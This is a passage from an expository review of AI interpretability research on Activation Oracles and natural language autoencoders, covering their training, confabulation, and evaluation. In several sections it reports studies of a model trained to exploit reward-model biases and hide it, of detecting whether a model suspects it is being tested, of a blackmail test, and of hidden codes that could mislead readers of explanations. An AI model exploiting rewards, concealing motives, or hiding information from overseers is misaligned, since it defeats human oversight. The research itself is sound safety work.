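Researchers take the training answers from an instruction, a label, the surrounding text or the target model's behaviour. Those sources cover few of the questions people would want to ask an oracle. To answer other kinds of questions, the oracle has to generalise correctly, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists among LatentQA's main technical challenges. The tests with secret words and altered activations show that oracles can generalise far beyond their training, but researchers could score those tests only because they had planted the answers.

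Most of the training answers also describe the text rather than how the target model processed it. An oracle that reconstructs the text and infers the answer from it can therefore get the same loss as one that reports what the target model represents. This is close to Christiano and colleagues' problem of the human simulator and the direct translator. Anthropic, whose researchers helped develop Activation Oracles, gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine the clues itself and wrongly report that the model represents the user as Irish.

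More data of the same kind also does not teach an oracle to admit uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to do this, and it often answers even when its confidence is low. Bauer and colleagues tried to reward better answers, but the language model they used as a judge could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones. They expect better results from training without known answers, in which an explainer's text must contain enough information to reconstruct the activation. In *Scalable end-to-end interpretability* (2025), Steinhardt favours training assistants on tasks with measurable results, which would help where researchers can measure the right thing.

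For the pneumothorax network, we could train an oracle to answer "Is there a drain?" because people can label the films. Those labels don't show whether the drain raised the network's score, so an oracle trained on them might answer "yes" to "Did the drain raise the score?" even for a network that ignores drains. To train it on the second question, we would have to edit the drain out of many films, run the network again and record how much each score changed.

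## Training an explainer to reconstruct activations from its own text

Activation Oracles learn from questions with known answers, but for most activations nobody knows what a correct description would be. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) scores descriptions without known answers. One model describes an activation in words, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone, and the description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to three Claude models and several open ones (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

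### From activation to text and back

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes three copies of the same language model:

- The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. For the Claude models they came from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
- The verbalizer is the explainer. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one word, and writes four or five short paragraphs about it.
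- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last word into a guess at the original.

With every activation $h$ scaled to length 1, the loss is the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\bigl[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\bigr]$$

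Here $V$ is the verbalizer, $z$ is the text it writes and $R$ is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Suppose guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.60 and the NLA's error is 0.18. The FVE is then $1 - 0.18/0.60 = 0.70$.

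The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the explanation as input and the original activation as the target. The verbalizer samples its words, so like the selectors it cannot learn by ordinary gradient descent, and it learns by reinforcement learning instead, with $-\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$ as its reward. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled several explanations of each activation and made the ones that scored above the group's average reward more likely. If four explanations give errors of 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the first and less likely to write the last. A penalty also discourages it from drifting far from how it wrote at the start of this stage.

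### The warm start

Training did not work when it started from plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while FVE went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a simpler task. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last word, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. One passage about a Korean political purge breaks off partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's summary lists the unfinished title, the formal style of a historical chronicle and the cabinet meeting that the passage is about to describe. They trained the verbalizer to produce such summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

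Claude received only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the target model was doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

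### What the loss does not require

The loss does not require the explanation to be readable or true. A verbalizer could write in a private code or copy out the input, and the reconstructor could easily recompute the activation from that copy. The length limit on explanations prevents the verbalizer from copying a long input in full, though explanations sometimes quote from it.

A readable explanation can also be false without lowering the FVE. Suppose an activation records whether an X-ray shows a chest drain, and the verbalizer writes "a lung edge is visible" whenever there is a drain and "no lung edge is visible" whenever there isn't. The reconstructor can learn this convention and restore the activation perfectly, so the FVE is 1 even though the explanations never mention the drain.

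Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation. A library shelf mark also identifies a book, but gives very little information about its contents. How serious this problem is depends on what kind of text training produces in practice.

### How the explanations change during training

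Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations on five tasks with known answers, such as classifying the text that the target model had read. Scores rose with FVE on all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On classification, the score of the explainer for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that simply read the input would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores are useful for comparing explainers but don't show that the tasks require one.

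In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and found that every score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations got worse at revealing when a passage of prose was written and how the model had solved a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction may replace details that would be more useful to a reader.

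Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also fine-tuned verbalizers on Pan and colleagues' questions to turn them into oracles. These oracles beat one that had no earlier training on activations. But more reconstruction training did not reliably improve them, and training first on a form of context prediction, which takes less compute, often worked about as well.

Writing quality fell steadily as training went on, which is unsurprising because the reward ignores it.

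### Confabulation

The explanations also contain many false claims about the input. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Most false claims are closer to the subject. For example, the explanation for a passage on Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage did not mention.

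Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations for neighbouring words. They therefore advise reading explanations for recurring themes and treating individual facts with suspicion.

In the original tests on Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used the same training method on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that the rate of false claims rose with FVE. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language-model judge compared each claim with the text up to the activation and classed 76% to 93% of the claims as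 unsupported or contradicted.

The two groups used different target models and different judges, so it isn't clear why one rate stayed flat and the other rose. Neither group found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

### Looking for hidden codes

If training had given the two models a code that depended on word choice or paragraph order, rewriting the text without changing its meaning would break it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in each explanation, paraphrased them and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. FVE dropped only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but those edits also remove information.

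This is good evidence against codes that depend on wording, but it cannot rule out a code that depends on false content. If the explainer falsely mentions a lung edge to stand for a drain, a French translation would still mention the lung edge, and the reconstructor would still infer the drain.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the correct description of every activation is known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A second reconstructor, trained without any of the pair's explanations, could make little use of it. Changing the coded claims affected the original reconstructor 53% to 89% of the time, but the second only 8% to 23%. Dingeto does not attribute the false details in Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to such codes,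 and thinks the correct details are mostly missing from the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims from explanations one at a time to measure how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim that fitted the subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results for individual explanations were too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

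### Russian answers to English prompts

The best example of what NLAs can do despite these errors comes from pre-release testing of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language, and nobody knew why.

Researchers ran the NLA over a conversation in which the model had switched to Russian. Well before the reply began, the explanations described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The prompt contained the word "vodka", but the references to Russian started before it. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

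They then counted the names of languages in the explanations for five conversations that had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case the language of the eventual reply kept coming up long before the model used it, while other foreign languages hardly came up. So the NLA's mentions of foreign languages weren't random.

This suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated Russian prompts into English but forgotten to translate the answers, the model would have learned to look for faint signs of a foreign speaker and reply in that person's language. The researchers looked for such examples in the data and found them.

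The researchers could look at the faulty data directly, so the finding doesn't depend on any single sentence from the NLA. It doesn't show that the model believed anything about the user's first language, since the same data could teach a model to connect slightly odd English with answers in another language without any such belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an oracle would have been less useful here, because someone would have had to think of asking about Russian, and the question itself might have prompted the oracle to answer yes.

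Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and to audit a model with a hidden objective.

### Editing an explanation to steer the model

If an explanation describes something that the target model uses, changing the explanation and converting it back into an activation should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentions a rabbit.

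They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between the two, $\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$, gave them a direction to add at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or more, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

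The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt had a rule rewarding even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often than when steered with a random direction.

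Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which adding the direction works like adding "even numbers lose points" to the prompt. Under that reading, the activation affects the choice, but nobody has shown that it contains a belief. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

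Both experiments test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. The direction depends only on the two texts, so an explanation written by someone who guessed "rabbit" without looking at the activation could have steered the model just as well.

### Changing the warm start

Claude's summaries are guesses, so it matters whether reinforcement learning corrects the wrong ones. A replication on Qwen2.5-7B tested this by changing the summaries and keeping nearly everything else in Anthropic's released recipe, though it used 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With normal summaries, it reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75.

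In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer added it to every explanation. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run, it had stopped. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, where it was harder to remove. The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The likely reason is the 150-token limit on explanations. A remark that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor, so the verbalizer does better to use the space for something else.

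In the third version, Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the explainers' claims about 1,000 new texts. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, whether or not it would convince a reader.

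| Summaries used for the warm start | FVE after the warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The explainer that started with false summaries ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal explainer, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning removed the remarks about Carthage because they didn't help reconstruction, but it gave little incentive to remove false statements that varied with the input. The normal explainer became less accurate during training, which is consistent with Lek and colleagues' findings.

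The researchers propose two reasons why false explanations can reconstruct activations so well. The first is that a few true words may account for most of the reconstruction. Even when told to make everything up, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the final paragraph of an explanation, which deals with that word, matters far more than the others. In a side experiment, an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

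The second reason is that the false statements may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages for texts about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn to treat such a village as a sign that the text is about those crafts. This reason is more speculative than the first, but both could apply.

The experiment covered one small, fairly old model with little training data, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. The explainer for Opus 4.6 was considerably more accurate. The text supported about 64% of its claims about themes, 28% about named things and 24% about details. However, its FVE was only 0.61, so a higher FVE does not mean a more truthful explainer across different models either.

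### Chalnev's independent version

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed almost the same design, using Qwen3-8B. Chalnev warm-started the explainer on about 50,000 examples of answering LatentQA questions or predicting nearby words, with no summaries of what a model might be thinking. Chalnev then trained the explainer for 4,000 steps to make the rebuilt activation point more closely in the same direction as the original.

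Like Anthropic's, these explanations contained false details. When the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the explainer wrote about Sarah giving away marbles. Such errors therefore appear even without Claude's summaries.

Those explanations were still specific enough to identify their activations. Chalnev reconstructed 1,000 activations from their explanations, and 95.7% of the reconstructions were closer to the correct original than to any other. Chalnev says this mostly confirms that activations can be converted to text and back, not that the descriptions are good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites the result as the earliest evidence that training for reconstruction produces text that identifies activations without describing them.

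The explanations leave out information that linear probes can recover from the activations. In each of six classification tasks, a probe fitted to the activation outscored GPT-5 reading the explanation. On the sentiment of film reviews, the probe scored 88.5% and GPT-5 scored 72.5%. On identifying the language of a text, the probe scored 99.5% and GPT-5 scored 50.7%, which is close to guessing. Adding multilingual training text raised GPT-5's score only to 78.5%. Someone who already knows what they want to ask about an activation will usually do better with a probe.

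Chalnev also warns that the explainer, like an oracle, can draw its own conclusions, for example by solving a maths problem that the target model hasn't finished.

### Rewarding true claims

One remedy is to reward the verbalizer for accurate explanations. The simplest attempt, described in the forum post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* (2026), adds to the reward the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the input. If the explanation mentions Jake and 17 and the input contains only Jake, this share is 0.5. Over 800 steps on Qwen 3.6-27B, the share rose from 0.124 to 0.417 while FVE stayed at about 0.42. So the verbalizer could replace many of its false names with real ones without making reconstruction worse.

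The test covers only one model, though, and counts only exact matches. An explanation that says Jake robbed a bank gets full credit if Jake appears anywhere in the text, even if the text mentions no robbery. More than half of the names and numbers were still wrong at the end.

The same post reports that reconstruction had depended heavily on false details. Swapping all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation for others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, while rewriting its topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. Dingeto seems to have found the opposite. When he changed 1,517 specific claims in Anthropic's Qwen2.5-7B explanations one at a time, reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. This figure is a lower bound, because the test misses many claims that matter. Changing one name may also have little effect when several others point to the same subject,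 whereas swapping them all can change the subject itself, as in one example where Bing Maps became Stripe Payment.

After 500 steps of ordinary training, Bazzani and Mossing added a final 50 in which a language model judged whole claims, and the explainer was rewarded for true ones and penalised for false ones. Accuracy rose substantially in all three runs. The only meaningful loss was that the explanations became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is hard to get wrong. Bauer and colleagues had also heard complaints that oracles were vague and hedged too much.

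Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement, because the verbalizer had only rearranged its sentences. Dingeto then changed the target model instead, training it to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. With Pythia-160M, a very small language model, new explainers stated those facts correctly 44% to 46% of the time, up from almost never. This method requires retraining the target model and knowing in advance which facts will matter, so it doesn't help explain a model that already exists.

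### Changing the reconstruction task

Lek and colleagues left truth out of the reward and made the reconstruction task more demanding. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "it is horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right average to zero, just as all four do. A reconstructor that must give a single answer does no better with this explanation than without it, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

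Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the explanation "it is horizontal" is enough to show that the original points right, and the verbalizer gets credit for it. Training repeats this at many noise levels.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard NLA | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
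|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The explanations were about as useful for classifying the text and contained fewer false claims, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly keeps the rate of false claims from rising during training and does much less to reduce those already present after the warm start. Lek and colleagues tested only three fairly small models, relied on automated judges, and caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the results.

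Their judge also skipped claims about the target model's hidden computation, which can't be checked against the input. Bazzani and Mossing did test one question of this kind, whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer. The explanations got better at revealing this during the first 100 training steps, but neither longer training nor any of the method changes they tried improved them further.

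## Checking a trained explainer

When an explanation mentions a plan, a suspicion or a hidden motive, we can't check it by looking in the text, as we could if it mentioned a rabbit, so we have to test the explainer indirectly. It makes sense to start with the easiest test, because it can show that a high score is weak evidence that the explanations are correct.

### A baseline that sees only the text

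As a baseline, we give the same questions to a model that receives the text the target model read, but none of its activations. Suppose an explainer answers 85% of 1,000 questions correctly and the baseline answers 83%. We can then credit only the two-point difference to the activations. The explainer may have used them for more of its answers, but the test gives no evidence that it did.

Even the two-point difference could be due to chance. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the explainer alone was right on 60 and the baseline alone was right on 40. The difference of 20 is twice its standard error, which is about $\sqrt{60+40} = 10$. With 200 questions in the same proportions, the difference would be 4 and its standard error about 4.5, so chance could easily produce it.

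In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on questions from earlier tests of explainers. Each question asks for a fact about something in the text, such as the currency of the United States. They tested Patchscopes, an untrained method that inserts a single activation into a language model, and an explainer that was trained on Pan and colleagues' LatentQA data and received the activations for every token. The baseline was the target model, given the text and the question. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

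| Question | LatentQA explainer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 31% | 82% |
| Country a food comes from | 45% | 21% | 58% |
| Position an athlete plays | 66% | 41% | 59% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84% | 73% | 76% |
| Company that makes a product | 67% | 32% | 67% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 28% | 43% |
| Average | 64% | 38% | 64% |

With Ministral-8B-Instruct as the target, the averages were 61%, 27% and 68%. Patchscopes did worse even though it had many attempts at each question and only one had to contain the answer.

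The LatentQA explainer beat the baseline on both questions about athletes, and for Llama the margin was statistically significant. The activations may have helped, but the scoring also favoured the explainer. An answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and LatentQA training teaches a model to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model often takes longer to give the answer.

The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations. An ordinary Llama that saw only the reconstructed text answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as the explainer. So the explainer could have achieved its score by recovering the text and answering from it.

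When an explainer ties with the baseline, we can't tell from these questions whether it uses activations. Beating the baseline shows that the activations supplied some information, provided that the baseline received every word the target model did. In Pan and colleagues' test with hidden personas, the GPT-4 baseline did not receive all of those words.

### When the explainer and the target have learned different things

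When an explainer is a language model, it can use its own knowledge to answer questions about the target. To separate that knowledge from the target's, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people, which the explainers had never seen. Each person had six attributes, including a country of origin and a favourite food.

The data came in three versions. In the first, the attributes fitted the names, so a person with a Japanese name might come from Japan. The second shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third used invented names and invented attributes. On country of origin, the LatentQA explainer scored 72% on the first version and 3% on the second. With the shuffled data, the explainers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. On the third version, both methods scored 0%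 on every attribute, although the target model had learned the facts.

The zeros are not conclusive by themselves, because a model can learn a fact without that fact appearing in the activations an explainer receives. On a later version of the test with at most ten possible answers per attribute, even a linear probe fitted to the activations averaged only about 25%. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, which had much more varied training, also did better than this on shuffled biographies.

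In the reverse experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the explainer had learned the invented facts but the target model, an ordinary Llama, had not. A faithful explainer would have scored zero. The LatentQA explainer averaged 27% over the six attributes, compared with 24% when the target had learned the facts too. Guessing probably accounts for part of both scores, since there were so few possible answers, but the explainer did no better when the target had learned the facts.

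### Planted facts and rules

These biographies are one example of a general check in which researchers give the target model something nobody could guess and then see whether the explainer finds it. Earlier sections described other examples, such as the secret words in Taboo and the weights that Plunkett and colleagues taught their models to use.

For the pneumothorax classifier, we could train one network to follow the drain and another to follow the lung edge. The two networks would give about the same score on films that show both features, so someone who saw only the film and the score could do no better than 50% at guessing which network produced the score. An explainer that did much better would have to be using the activations. We would also need to run each network on films with only one of the features to confirm that it had learned its rule.

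Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a much harder version with a planted motive. The target was a copy of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the target to try to find out why it behaved oddly. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the target had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it favoured chocolate.

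*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that agents with an NLA, but no access to the training data, managed this in 12% to 15% of runs, four to five times as often as the baselines. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found explanations that described the choice as a known reward-model bias.

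However, the NLA started as a copy of the target, so it had learned about the fictional study too. It may have supplied the connection from its own weights, as the explainers did in the reverse experiment with invented people. Running the same NLA on activations from a Haiku without the planted motive would help settle this. If the explanations still mentioned reward-model biases, that content would be coming from the NLA's weights. An auditor might not care about the source, since the explainer in a real audit would also start as a copy of the suspect model, and the lead would be useful either way. The source does matter if someone wants to cite the explanation as evidence of what the target was computing.

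An explainer can also fail the test because of the layer the activations come from. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a later layer, the NLA's explanations often mentioned individual biases but never mentioned reward models. An explainer that detects a planted motive may still miss motives that arise in ordinary training, which could be less distinct and harder to put into words.

### Reasoning that was never written down

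Unlike a planted fact, which stays in the target model's weights, reasoning happens anew for each input. Language models can solve some easy maths problems without writing any steps, and *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026) tested whether NLAs reveal the unwritten steps. It used about 900 easy problems from competitions for American middle schools and Hungarian high schools. The target model had to answer immediately, and the NLA described the target model's last activation before the answer. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each explanation.

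One of the best explanations came from a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Few explanations were this good. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B each solved 45.

| The explanation... | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
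|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| reads like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B did much worse. The graders also marked solution methods and intermediate values, but they agreed less about these than about whether the answer appeared. Their agreement was 0.985 on the answer, 0.73 on the method and 0.59 on the values, where 1 is perfect agreement.

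Some of the low figures may have causes other than the explainer. The activations came from about two thirds of the way through each model, possibly before the model had computed its answer. On harder problems, the model's answer may have been a guess.

The high figures are also difficult to interpret. An explainer could recover the problem and the likely answer from the activation, then make up steps that connect them. Several results make this hard to rule out:

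- Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation explanations from the problem statements alone. The best of ten imitations let the reconstructor rebuild the activation as well as the real explanation did, although a single imitation was usually worse.
- In a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys, the researchers varied the price. For all three NLAs, the average activation over these versions was closer to the original than the NLA's reconstruction was. On this narrow set, in other words, FVE was below zero. The explanations therefore can't be relied on to track the numbers that the steps depend on.
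- An oracle for Qwen3-8B that received activations from the problem text wrote fluent, correct solutions. It seemed to do so just as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong.

Problems the target model gets wrong are the better test, because a correct solution can't accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer. On those problems, only one of Gemma's 78 explanations read like a chain of thought, and none of Llama's did.

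The most promising explanation of a mistake shows how much checking such explanations need. Gemma was asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers edited the mistake out of the explanation and steered Gemma with the difference between the two versions, it answered 6.

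But Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without the explanation. The steering result was also weaker than it looked. Over 65 candidate problems, steering with a problem's own edited explanation corrected Gemma 11 times, and steering with the edit from a different problem corrected it 10 times. For many of these problems, any disturbance seems to have been enough to correct Gemma's answer.

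### Changing the situation

Nobody can observe whether a model suspects that someone is testing it, so we can't check an explanation of that suspicion the way we mark a maths answer right or wrong. Instead, we can change the situation in ways that should make the suspicion stronger or weaker, and see whether the explanations change to match.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, ran the NLA on them, and had a grader check the explanations for signs that the model thought it was in a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one explanation showed such signs. The grader had to ignore remarks that only described a task's format. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

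They first compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model's output contained no mention of a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. Dubach gives rates of 26% for SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering problems, and under 1% for real traffic on claude.ai.

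Next, they changed the activations directly. They found a direction by comparing activations on a prompt that announced a test with those on a similar prompt that didn't, then added or subtracted a small amount of it while the model responded. On all six evaluations, adding it raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

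The explanations moved as predicted each time, but the rates mean little on their own. If the NLA's explanations were independent of each other, flagging 0.6% of them would flag 26% of transcripts when 50 tokens are checked in each, since $1 - 0.994^{50} \approx 0.26$. Checking 200 tokens would raise that to 70%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. The measure can also miss obvious cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own words did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

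The explainer could also have produced this pattern by recognising the benchmark itself, since some explanations named SWE-bench. It would then flag tests more often than real conversations, and rewritten prompts less often, whether or not the target suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because the NLA receives only one activation at a time, but they describe that as speculation. The steering experiment is better evidence because the prompt stayed the same, but it shows only that the explainer responds to a "this is a test" direction after someone has added it.

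A text-only baseline would help here too. We could give another model the transcript up to each of the 50 tokens and count how often it recognised a test. If its rates rose and fell with the NLA's, we would learn little about the target from the comparisons with real traffic and rewritten prompts.

A clean result can also be misleading. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* found that an NLA's explanations sometimes gave no clue about the situation. The alternatives had other problems: a model asked directly sometimes didn't recognise the test, and an explainer that answers questions could draw on the wrong activations.

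### Predicting the target with and without the explanation

The last check is whether a reader who has the explanation predicts the target model's output better than a reader who doesn't. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tested this with people and five kinds of explanation, including LIME. They used test inputs that participants hadn't seen explained, and balanced the cases where the model was right and wrong so that nobody could do well just by giving the correct answer. Explanations clearly helped in very few cases. LIME improved predictions for tabular data, and explanations that used typical examples helped people predict how the output would change when the input did. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much they helped.

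That study used small classifiers and methods that now look old. In more recent work, language models often act as the reader, as in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where models' written explanations of their own answers did help. The evidence for NLAs is weaker. In the study of competition problems, Opus 4.7 guessed why Gemma had made a mistake, once with the NLA's explanation and once without. In 61% of cases, three judges all rated the two guesses as definitely the same. In those cases, either the mistake was obvious without the explanation or the explanation didn't make it clear.

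Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, tested a prediction that matters more for oversight, namely whether the model would have answered differently without pressure from the user. Sood asked the model survey questions twice, once as written and once with pressure towards one option, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. A case counted as swayed if the model changed its answer to the option Sood had pushed. The first run showed how the model answered without pressure, but the NLA had access only to the second. Sood then used a simple classifier to try to identify the swayed cases from the words of the NLA's explanations.

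| Type of pressure | AUC from the explanation | AUC from the model's answer alone | AUC from a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a stated preference | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| "Most people chose this option" | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The classifier identified the model's answer from the explanations almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98, and could usually identify the direction of the pressure. But the explanations were no more useful than the answer itself for determining whether the pressure had changed the answer. The probe's scores show that the activations contained more information about this than the NLA's explanations did, especially in the second case.

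Sood also added to each explanation a sentence saying whether the pressure had worked. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, so reconstruction training had probably not rewarded the explainer for including this information.

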